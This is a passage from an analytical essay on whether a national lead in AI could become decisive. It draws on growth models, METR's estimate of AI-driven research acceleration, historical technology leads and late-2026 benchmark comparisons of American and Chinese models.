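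The development flywheel works even when knowledge leaks. Deployment improves the technology, and better technology leads to more deployment. With ample hardware, the lead runs away if

βρ > λx·λz

so the two halves of the loop, multiplied together, have to outweigh the two rates of decay.

The third route, the hardware moat, operates when chips are scarce. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and becomes richer still. With fast capital markets, this happens if

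βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Scarce hardware slows both economies, but it can protect the leader because the follower is too poor to buy the hardware it needs. Slow capital markets delay a runaway lead but don't prevent one.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives some evidence of reinvestment. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. More revenue buys more compute. But Sytsma's loop depends on the income gap between whole economies, which company revenues don't measure.

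#### The numbers Sytsma puts in

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Deployment prompted by better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Hardware investment prompted by higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 |
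| τ | Drag from a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| η | Productivity of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 |
| δ | Yearly depreciation of capital | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |

Some of these ranges have an empirical basis. Sytsma bases λz on how quickly smartphones spread and λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly today's share of world output spent on cloud infrastructure to 10 per cent, as in a wartime mobilisation. He acknowledges that he has no evidence for β and ρ, which describe the flywheel, and lets them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

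The top of the range for λx matters most, and its derivation looks shaky. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. He uses a fourfold rate, which is an increase of three times the current rate. He then counts half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy and assumes that a quarter of the speed-up never reaches the follower. Software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, so he gets 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

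But that product measures how much faster the leader's technology grows than the follower's. A constant difference belongs with φ in the first equation, or with *a* in the one-line model. λx is positive only if the difference in growth increases as the gap widens, and the estimate of a fourfold speed-up doesn't show that it does.

#### What comes out

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each parameter at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. After 20 simulated years, 20 to 24 per cent of runs were converging, depending on the length of the head start. Another 39 to 62 per cent had reached a hundredfold income gap, which takes a difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year. The rest were still diverging, but slowly, with the leader on average only about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but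 hardly changed the share of runs that diverged.

Sytsma overstates his result in a shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, when he concludes that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. These runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap.

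By a rough calculation, about 2,500 of the 4,000 draws had a positive λx, and about 78 per cent of those reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 per cent. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance but accepts the rest of the model would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent instead of 50.

Of those 82 runs, 80 came from the hardware moat and only two from the flywheel. Sytsma attributes this partly to the narrow conditions the flywheel needs, but the flywheel's inequality is easy to satisfy. At the middle of his ranges, βρ is 0.25 and λx·λz is about 0.03 (taking λx from the negative part of its range). He also argues, more convincingly, that deployment soon outgrows the available chips, and from then on the lead depends on who can pay for more. The two sides of the hardware moat's inequality are much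 closer, with middle values of about 0.026 on the left and 0.028 on the right.

The explosive runs took about 10 years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, though some took as little as three. The median for the others was 14.5 years. Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" meant restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and learning together. Its strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an explosion but in only 12 per cent of those with one. "Ecosystem containment", which tried to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, prevented the gap in 19 per cent of the runs without an explosion and 1 per cent of those with one.

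These percentages support only limited conclusions. The group without an explosion is so small that each run counts for more than a percentage point. Even the strongest denial policy lowered λx by only 0.06, so a run that began at 0.25 still had an explosion afterwards. The finding that weak measures don't stop a strong explosion is close to true by definition. Sytsma's advice to act early is better supported, at least for explosive leads, because strong denial prevented about a quarter of them when it began early enough.

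#### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can do all human work, that it always does what its owners want and that no third country matters. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the first assumption and finds that a runaway lead remains possible, though its timing and size may change. The second assumption excludes the danger central to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, that the leader loses control of what it builds. Sytsma also doesn't claim that income is the same as power, and Fearon's point about small nuclear states shows that it isn't.

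The most important simplification may be that the rates never change. Followers often catch up more easily when they are far behind, because they have more to imitate. Sytsma concedes in a footnote that if catching up grew stronger with the gap, some of his unlimited leads would become very large but finite.

Growth can also hit physical limits. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model a rivalry between two nations whose AI depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each input takes time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may stall for lack of electricity, and a rival may attack whichever input is scarcest. They expect growth to follow an S-curve, fast at first and then levelling off, unless a country can get more of these inputs from abroad. Their model has no numbers yet, and they assume the S-curve rather than derive it. Still, if the leader reached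 such limits first, the feedback that widens its lead would weaken just as the lead was becoming large.

### From compute to research speed

Both models need a figure for how much an advantage in inputs is worth. Parrack (2026) offers one for compute in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a Forethought article arguing that America has room to slow down. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that with equally capable AI this "may amount to something like 1.9x faster research".

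If speed rises as a power of compute, these two figures give the exponent:

3.5^e = 1.9, so e = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

That is close to a square-root rule. Doubling compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes research about twice as fast. Parrack puts the total American compute advantage at about 9 to 1, which would make research about 3.1 times as fast (9^0.51) if American laboratories pooled their chips. But they don't pool them. They compete, keep secrets from one another and presumably run many of the same experiments.

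The exponent rests on Parrack's judgement that research "parallelizes imperfectly". Researchers learn less from ten experiments run at once than from ten run in sequence, because each result can guide the next experiment. How much less has to be estimated, and 1.9 is a rounded guess, not a measured difference between American and Chinese laboratories.

Another model gives a similar answer. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If two laboratories had equally good researchers, the one with 3.5 times as much compute would make software progress about 1.8 times as fast, and a ninefold advantage would make it about 2.7 times as fast. This assumes that the extra compute is used only for experiments. If it also runs AI researchers,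 labour rises along with compute, and the combined exponent moves from 0.45 towards 1. Parrack likewise argues that a given advantage in chips is worth more as AI becomes better at research.

A laboratory that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival pulls ahead by 0.9 months of the rival's work every month, so *a* in the one-line model would be 0.9. With d = 0.1 and no feedback, the lead would settle at nine months, but Parrack describes the American lead in research as only a few months. For the lead to hold steady at four months, the follower would have to close more than a fifth of the gap every month (0.9 / 4 ≈ 0.22). Copying may be that effective, or the speed advantage may be smaller than Parrack thinks or too recent to have had its full effect.

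### How strong the feedback is now

Recursive self-improvement is the usual reason for expecting a large *f*. But AI that speeds up research doesn't automatically widen a lead, since the follower has AI too. If Chinese models follow exactly the same path as American ones six months later, and speed up Chinese research just as much when they arrive, the lead stays at six months of calendar time however fast progress becomes. But those six months contain more and more progress, so the lead widens when measured in fixed units, as G is. In this case *f* is the monthly growth rate of AI's contribution to research speed.

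The most detailed evidence on that growth is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the baseline is the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

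The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

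Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but the company's own estimates are consistent with it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said the speed-up from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of two, while a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

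Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration in progress is due to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute produces some of the progress. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent. This matters for the lead because a rival can get similar AI by copying it, but can't copy chips.

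These estimates give a rough value for *f*. If AI's contribution grew smoothly over a year from nothing to the 1.8-fold speed-up that METR's central figures imply, it grew by about 5 per cent a month, so *f* would be about 0.05. If AI deserves less than half the credit, as Tadepalli argues, *f* would be below about 0.035. At either value, a lead would lengthen but not grow without limit, provided the follower closes at least a tenth of the gap each month. For *f* to exceed that rate of catch-up, AI's contribution would have to grow more than 3.3-fold in a year. This assumes that the follower gets as much help from a given model as the leader did. A follower with too few chips to run its AI researchers would get less, and *f* would be higher.

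Growth that fast is conceivable. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic has said Claude increasingly helps to develop newer versions of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Mowshowitz quotes a projection from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But leading research doesn't necessarily make it faster. Even if AI did a quarter of the work instantly, research overall would be only 1.33 times as fast unless the remaining work sped up too.

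Code output has the same problem. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR considers a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding, where nothing can substitute for that work. However fast the coding becomes, the researcher's useful output can't more than double.

Choosing which experiments to run could be another such bottleneck. Suppose, for illustration, that AI improved at this so quickly that the amount learned from a given amount of experimental compute doubled every three months. Experiments would be 16 times as efficient after a year. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, research would then be 3.5 times as fast, just above the 3.3-fold threshold. If the doubling took six months instead, research would be only 1.9 times as fast.

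METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it reveals little about whether AI can produce the new ideas that large gains may depend on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and *f* depends on the difference between the two countries.

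## What earlier technological leads brought

Formal models need a figure for how fast followers catch up, and history is the only long record of that. Three cases are especially useful: Britain's industrial lead, the American nuclear monopoly and American leadership in computing. In each, one country was clearly ahead in a technology that people thought decisive, a capable rival tried to catch up, and enough time has passed to see what happened. But the three are a poor sample, because people arguing about AI like to cite them and rarely mention technologies that once looked decisive and came to little. They therefore probably exaggerate what a lead is worth. With only three cases, any pattern could also be a coincidence.

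### Britain's century

Britain began to mechanise cotton spinning in the 1760s and led the world in industry for about a century. By most estimates the American economy became larger than Britain's in the 1870s and overtook it in output per person soon after 1900. CNAS (2018) credits Britain's technological and organisational leadership with making it the leading power in Europe, ahead of France and Prussia, and with fuelling its expansion overseas. In the Opium War of 1839–42, for example, steam-powered gunboats helped Britain defeat China, which had a far larger population, and take Hong Kong Island. Britain kept the island until 1997, long after its industrial lead had gone.

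It's hard to say how much of this came from technology, since Britain also had a powerful navy, an existing empire and cheap coal. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding covers this period in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he doesn't claim to explain Britain's rise as a whole. He asks only how technology drove the rise, if it did.

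Britain tried to stop other countries from catching up. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorised the machine designs. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. Manufacturers on the Continent hired British mechanics. The bans may have slowed the spread of the technology, but America and much of western Europe industrialised anyway.

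Some effects of Britain's industrial lead long outlasted it. Sterling remained a major reserve currency into the 1960s, and more than half the world's railway track still uses the gauge of the early English lines. This is reasonable evidence that a technological leader can set standards for generations, but weaker evidence that those standards benefit the leader much, because a track gauge confers little power, and sterling's position owed as much to London's banks and the empire as to British factories.

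### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. America was the only nuclear power for those four years, but it gained surprisingly little from this after the war with Japan ended. In 1946 Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. America responded by flying in food and coal. The monopoly may have deterred something worse, such as an attack on western Europe, but there is no way to confirm this.

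One reason is that the lead was smaller than it looked. America had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. Another is that President Truman did not want to attack the Soviet Union with them, although some Americans urged him to strike before it had a bomb of its own. The case shows that a monopoly didn't bring dominance to a fairly restrained government with a small arsenal. It is weaker evidence of what a ruthless government with a large one could have done. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a reliable monopoly would settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against adversaries without nuclear weapons.

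General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to catch up. He was confident partly because the United States and Britain were trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. But the Soviet Union found enough ore in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and its zone of Germany. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied much else that it needed, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the Nagasaki one. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet test was 1953.

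A decade later American officials made the opposite mistake. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts how they feared that the Soviet Union was deploying nuclear missiles faster than the United States, and built up their own missile force in response. By the early 1960s it was clear that America had been ahead all along. In both cases officials had to guess what a secretive rival was doing, and their estimates were off by years.

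The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set a lasting rule that favours early movers. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a device before 1967. The Soviet Union and China also qualified, so the rule entrenched a small group that included America's main rivals.

The space race lasted longer but produced even less of an advantage for the country that moved first. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961, but America landed the first people on the Moon in 1969. Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that these milestones let everyone agree on who was ahead, whereas AI development is continuous, so a first-mover advantage may be fleeting. He adds that the space race mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace, while AI should affect the whole economy. This broader effect makes the stakes in AI larger, even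 if the lead is shorter.

### Computing and the challenge from Japan

American leadership in computing suggests that technological leads do not always fade. Americans invented the transistor in 1947 and the integrated circuit about a decade later, and American firms still lead much of the industry.

In the 1980s, US policymakers feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japanese firms had licensed the transistor from its American owners in the 1950s, and Japan's government later brought its chipmakers together for joint research. In 1985 Intel stopped making the memory chips on which it had built its business. A year later Japan overtook the United States in worldwide chip sales.

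America regained first place in the chip industry in 1993. By then Japan had signed a trade agreement on chips, South Korean firms were undercutting Japanese memory makers, and American companies had moved into microprocessors and software, where Japan was weaker. Most manufacturing did not return, and the most advanced factories are now in Taiwan. But American firms kept their lead in chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking equipment. That is why the American government could restrict China's access to advanced chips in 2022, 75 years after the transistor was invented.

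This is the best historical support for the idea that a lead can last for decades and remain a source of power. But America had to win the lead again with each generation of products, and it lost some parts of the industry for good. The benefits also spread abroad, as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all grew rich partly by building on American inventions.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

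Ding draws a different lesson from the Japanese challenge. He argues that the big gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most of the economy. On his theory, the country that spreads such a technology through the most industries gains the most, though spreading it may take decades. The usual account, which political scientists call leading-sector theory, holds instead that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting near-monopoly profits from them.

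*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises Ding's account of the three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had an advantage because a large class of mechanics and engineers helped machinery spread through many trades. In the second, in the late 19th century, Germany had the leading chemists and chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further and faster in the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

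Not all of these cases fit the slogan often used to summarise them, "diffusion beats invention", because Britain both invented and spread its machinery, and America did the same with computers. Germany and Japan are the informative cases. Each led in the industries that leading-sector theory considers decisive, and neither overtook the United States, which is good evidence that dominating such an industry isn't enough. They don't show that a country can fall behind in the underlying technology without harm, since America was never far behind in either period.

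Ding explains why some countries spread technology better by looking at their "skill infrastructure", the education and training that widen the pool of engineers who can apply new technology. By this measure, a country with many competent engineers can outscore one with more brilliant scientists. In industrial Britain, this infrastructure included mechanics' institutes, which held lectures at night. By the computer age, it consisted of university degrees in computer science. Ding also tests the theory statistically by comparing software-engineering training with computerisation across many countries. For AI, he gives more weight to software skills and adoption by firms than to research spending, papers and patents, and on that basis he considers the United States better placed than China.

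Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which training institutions work. The argument could therefore become circular, with a country's institutions counted as good because the technology spread there. Ding concedes that the institutions have taken different forms but replies that their function has stayed the same. This doesn't entirely remove the problem, but the statistical comparison helps because it measures training separately from the technology's spread.

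Daniel Drezner objects that we recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. Ding points to research that tries to spot them early by counting the fields in which patents mention a technology. Drezner's objection matters less for AI, whose breadth few people now dispute, than for predicting what comes after it. His other objection is harder to answer. If the gains take decades to appear, a change in economic leadership may be well under way before any government can see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding replies that his job was to find out how technology changes the balance of power, and that acting on the answer is the politicians' job.

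David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake America because it had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of America's in the 1990s. Ding says about half, which is closer to the truth, and argues that the challenge was real because in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 per cent of American output per person and 71 per cent of American total output. China's total output is about 65 per cent of America's by the same measure.

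Kang is still right that Japan would have had to be twice as productive as America to match its total output, while China needs to be only a quarter as productive. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than America's. Kang also blames Japan's politics, arguing that a country that put off economic reform for a generation would have stagnated however it used computers. A single case can't separate these explanations, so Japan's experience is a weak guide to how far China can go.

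### How slowly technologies spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. They estimated when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve, since use typically grows fast at first and then more slowly. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that steam and motor ships, which they date from a patent of 1788, were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

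The 45-year average is a poor guide to a contest between two great powers, because it includes many poor countries that adopted nearly everything late. Japan is a better guide. In 1870 its income per person was 42 per cent of the average for today's OECD members, which are mostly rich economies. By 1980 it was 26 per cent above that average, and Japan had gone from adopting technologies late to adopting them about as early as the United States. A determined follower can therefore catch up completely, though Japan took about a century to do so.

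Lags have also been shrinking. In the 2008 draft, the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later, a trend that began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are below. The last column shows how intensively the average country uses a technology compared with advanced economies.

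| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag, in years | Intensity of use, relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
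| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The shortest lags are the least reliable. The method accepts estimates that place adoption up to ten years before the invention, and the estimates for 4G range from minus four to four years. The 4G data also count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Some recent inventions, such as solar power, have also spread slowly. But the general trend is too strong for these problems to account for it.

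The internet reached most countries within a few years, yet the average country uses it less than half as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found the same pattern in 25 technologies. Poor countries increasingly got new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how widely they used them grew. Together, these two trends account for most of the change in the world's income distribution over 200 years. This fits Ding's theory well, since a country can have a technology without using it throughout its economy.

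*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that gaps between countries in the use of a technology close by an average of 4 per cent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. Countries have converged three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones. Even that is far slower than the fifth of the gap that Chinese laboratories would have to close each month to hold a much faster American rival to a four-month lead. The adoption and capability rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first cover all countries and the second only the two strongest, but they suggest that a lead in adoption could last much longer than a lead in capability.

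### What armies have to change

Armed forces have often been slow to make good use of new technology, and the inventor isn't always the quickest. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. But the British navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it treated the carrier as a source of spotter planes for them. Japan and the United States used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

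According to Horowitz, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial cost is lower when the innovation uses commercial technology. The organisational change is large when the innovation alters what a force regards as its main task, or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits therefore favours rich, established powers, while a cheap one that upsets those habits can favour newcomers.

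The organisational demands of an innovation are hard to measure. Horowitz also applied his theory to suicide bombing, which is cheap but demands a great deal of a terrorist group, and he used a group's age as a measure of its rigidity. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF argue that the group's size would be a better measure. The dispute matters beyond terrorism because a theory whose main variable can be measured in several ways is hard to use for predictions, even though it is easy to fit to past cases.

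Horowitz saw two possibilities for AI in 2018. If military systems drew mainly on commercial AI, they would spread quickly and leave little first-mover advantage. If they required specialised military research, or computing that only the richest could afford, existing powers would gain more. Horowitz leans towards the first in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, where he expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas. In 2018 he was thinking of narrow systems, such as image recognition and programs that play Go. Frontier models have since become far more expensive, which favours the rich, but open-weight models give everyone else cheap access to slightly older capabilities.

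### How AI differs

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing. Slater had to rebuild machinery from memory, and Soviet engineers needed four years, a design from Fuchs and a large industrial effort to make one bomb. A country that stole a trained model could run it the same day, which makes a lead in capability more fragile than the historical ones. But the leader can also copy its model and offer it worldwide within hours, so it may win foreign users faster than Britain could ship machinery. It can also sell access to a model without handing it over. A foreign buyer of a spinning machine could take it apart, whereas a customer who uses an AI system over the internet sees only its answers, though those answers can be used to help train another model, a technique called distillation.

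AI might also shorten the long delay between invention and use. Past technologies spread slowly partly because countries had to train engineers to apply them, and a sufficiently capable AI could do some of that engineering itself. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case for this reason. If it is, countries would gain less from the broad base of skilled people that Ding emphasises and more from having the best model. Followers with few engineers would also benefit, provided they could get the AI. The organisational obstacles Horowitz describes would fall more slowly, because an admiral who prefers battleships may ignore good advice whether it comes from an AI or a junior officer.

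The strongest reason to doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI is that AI may speed up its own development. Earlier technologies had weaker versions of this feedback. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. This feedback didn't prevent rivals from catching up, but people still had to do the inventing, and rivals had inventors too. If AI took over the inventing, a follower's talent would matter less and its AI would matter more. That would favour a lasting lead, unless followers could copy the leader's advances as fast as it made them. It also makes the four-year nuclear monopoly a poor guide to how much a four-year lead in AI would matter.

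Advanced chips give the leader a chokepoint that Britain lacked. Coal and iron were common, and any good workshop could learn to build a spinning frame. Today one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, using lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The closest precedent is the attempt to corner the uranium market, which failed because the ore turned up elsewhere. Chip factories are much harder to replace than ore, because they depend on decades of know-how spread over many firms and countries. This concentration makes catching up harder than it was in the earlier cases, as long as the countries that control the supply chain cooperate. It also leaves the leader vulnerable to losing its supply, as Britain was when the American Civil War cut off most of the raw cotton for Lancashire's mills. A war over Taiwan could cut off America's supply of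 chips.

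## Measurements of the gap between leading models

American and Chinese AI are easier to compare than the American and Soviet bomb programmes were, because developers sell access to their models and outsiders can give them all the same tests. Estimates of the capability lead in late 2026 still ranged from about three months to about seven, and some were percentages that can't be converted into time.

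### How test scores become months

A six-point difference in scores might represent two weeks of progress or a year. Analysts convert the difference into time by finding the first date on which one of the leader's models matched or beat the follower's best score, then measuring how long ago that was.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measured this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days, or about three months.

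A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so "two months" and "three months" can describe the same pair of models. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates Kimi K3.1 Pro's first release to October. Using that date instead of the date the weights were published gives a lag of between one and two months.

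The method can measure a model's lead only after a rival matches its score. On 3 December the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody will know how long its lead is until a Chinese model reaches that score.

Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people often treat the two gaps as one. But Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Chinese models with private weights don't appear in the comparison.

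### Why the late-2026 estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and publishes a separate version for cybersecurity. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry applied the lag method to the cyber version in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, led the open-weight models with 160, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. The American frontier therefore passed 160 between the two OpenAI models. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

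Epoch's estimate was also slightly out of date when it appeared. GLM-5.3 had been out since mid-September at the latest, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only just arriving. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, so it was about four months behind when it came out in October. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, when it estimated four to seven months. Neither model completed the hardest range, and three ranges are a small sample. Four months is still probably the best current figure for cybersecurity, because it comes from directly comparing a recent Chinese model with an American one whose release date is known.

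The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was further behind in general than in cybersecurity. CAISI judged it roughly level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and level on cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those are lags of six months and four months, so Chinese models are not consistently three months behind in general and further behind in cybersecurity. The measured gap seems to depend as much on the choice of tests within a field as on the choice of field.

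Experts who try to look past the benchmarks also disagree. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and guessed six. His estimate is higher partly because he expected K3 to do less well in practice than on tests. The highest recent figure, nine months, comes from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, but it is a warning about how far Chinese models could slip, not a measurement.

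Other estimates measure the gap in performance rather than time. Stanford University's AI Index puts it at 2.7 percentage points, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported a record low of around 3 per cent in October. Two months later the Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), reported that every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points, or 28 per cent, below Claude Fable 5.2.

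The gap can't have grown ninefold in two months. Indices use different questions and scales, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Huxiu also gives enough information to roughly convert the gap into time. The best American score had risen by seven points in a little over a month, and at that rate 18 points is about three months of progress, much as Raschka found. But that was an unusually busy period for American releases. If the top score usually rises more slowly, 18 points would represent a longer lag.

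### The US and British governments' test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 caused the biggest argument about the gap in 2026. Moonshot announced it on 16 July, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted the results on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 and 59 for the two leaders, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

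A week after the announcement, the two governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

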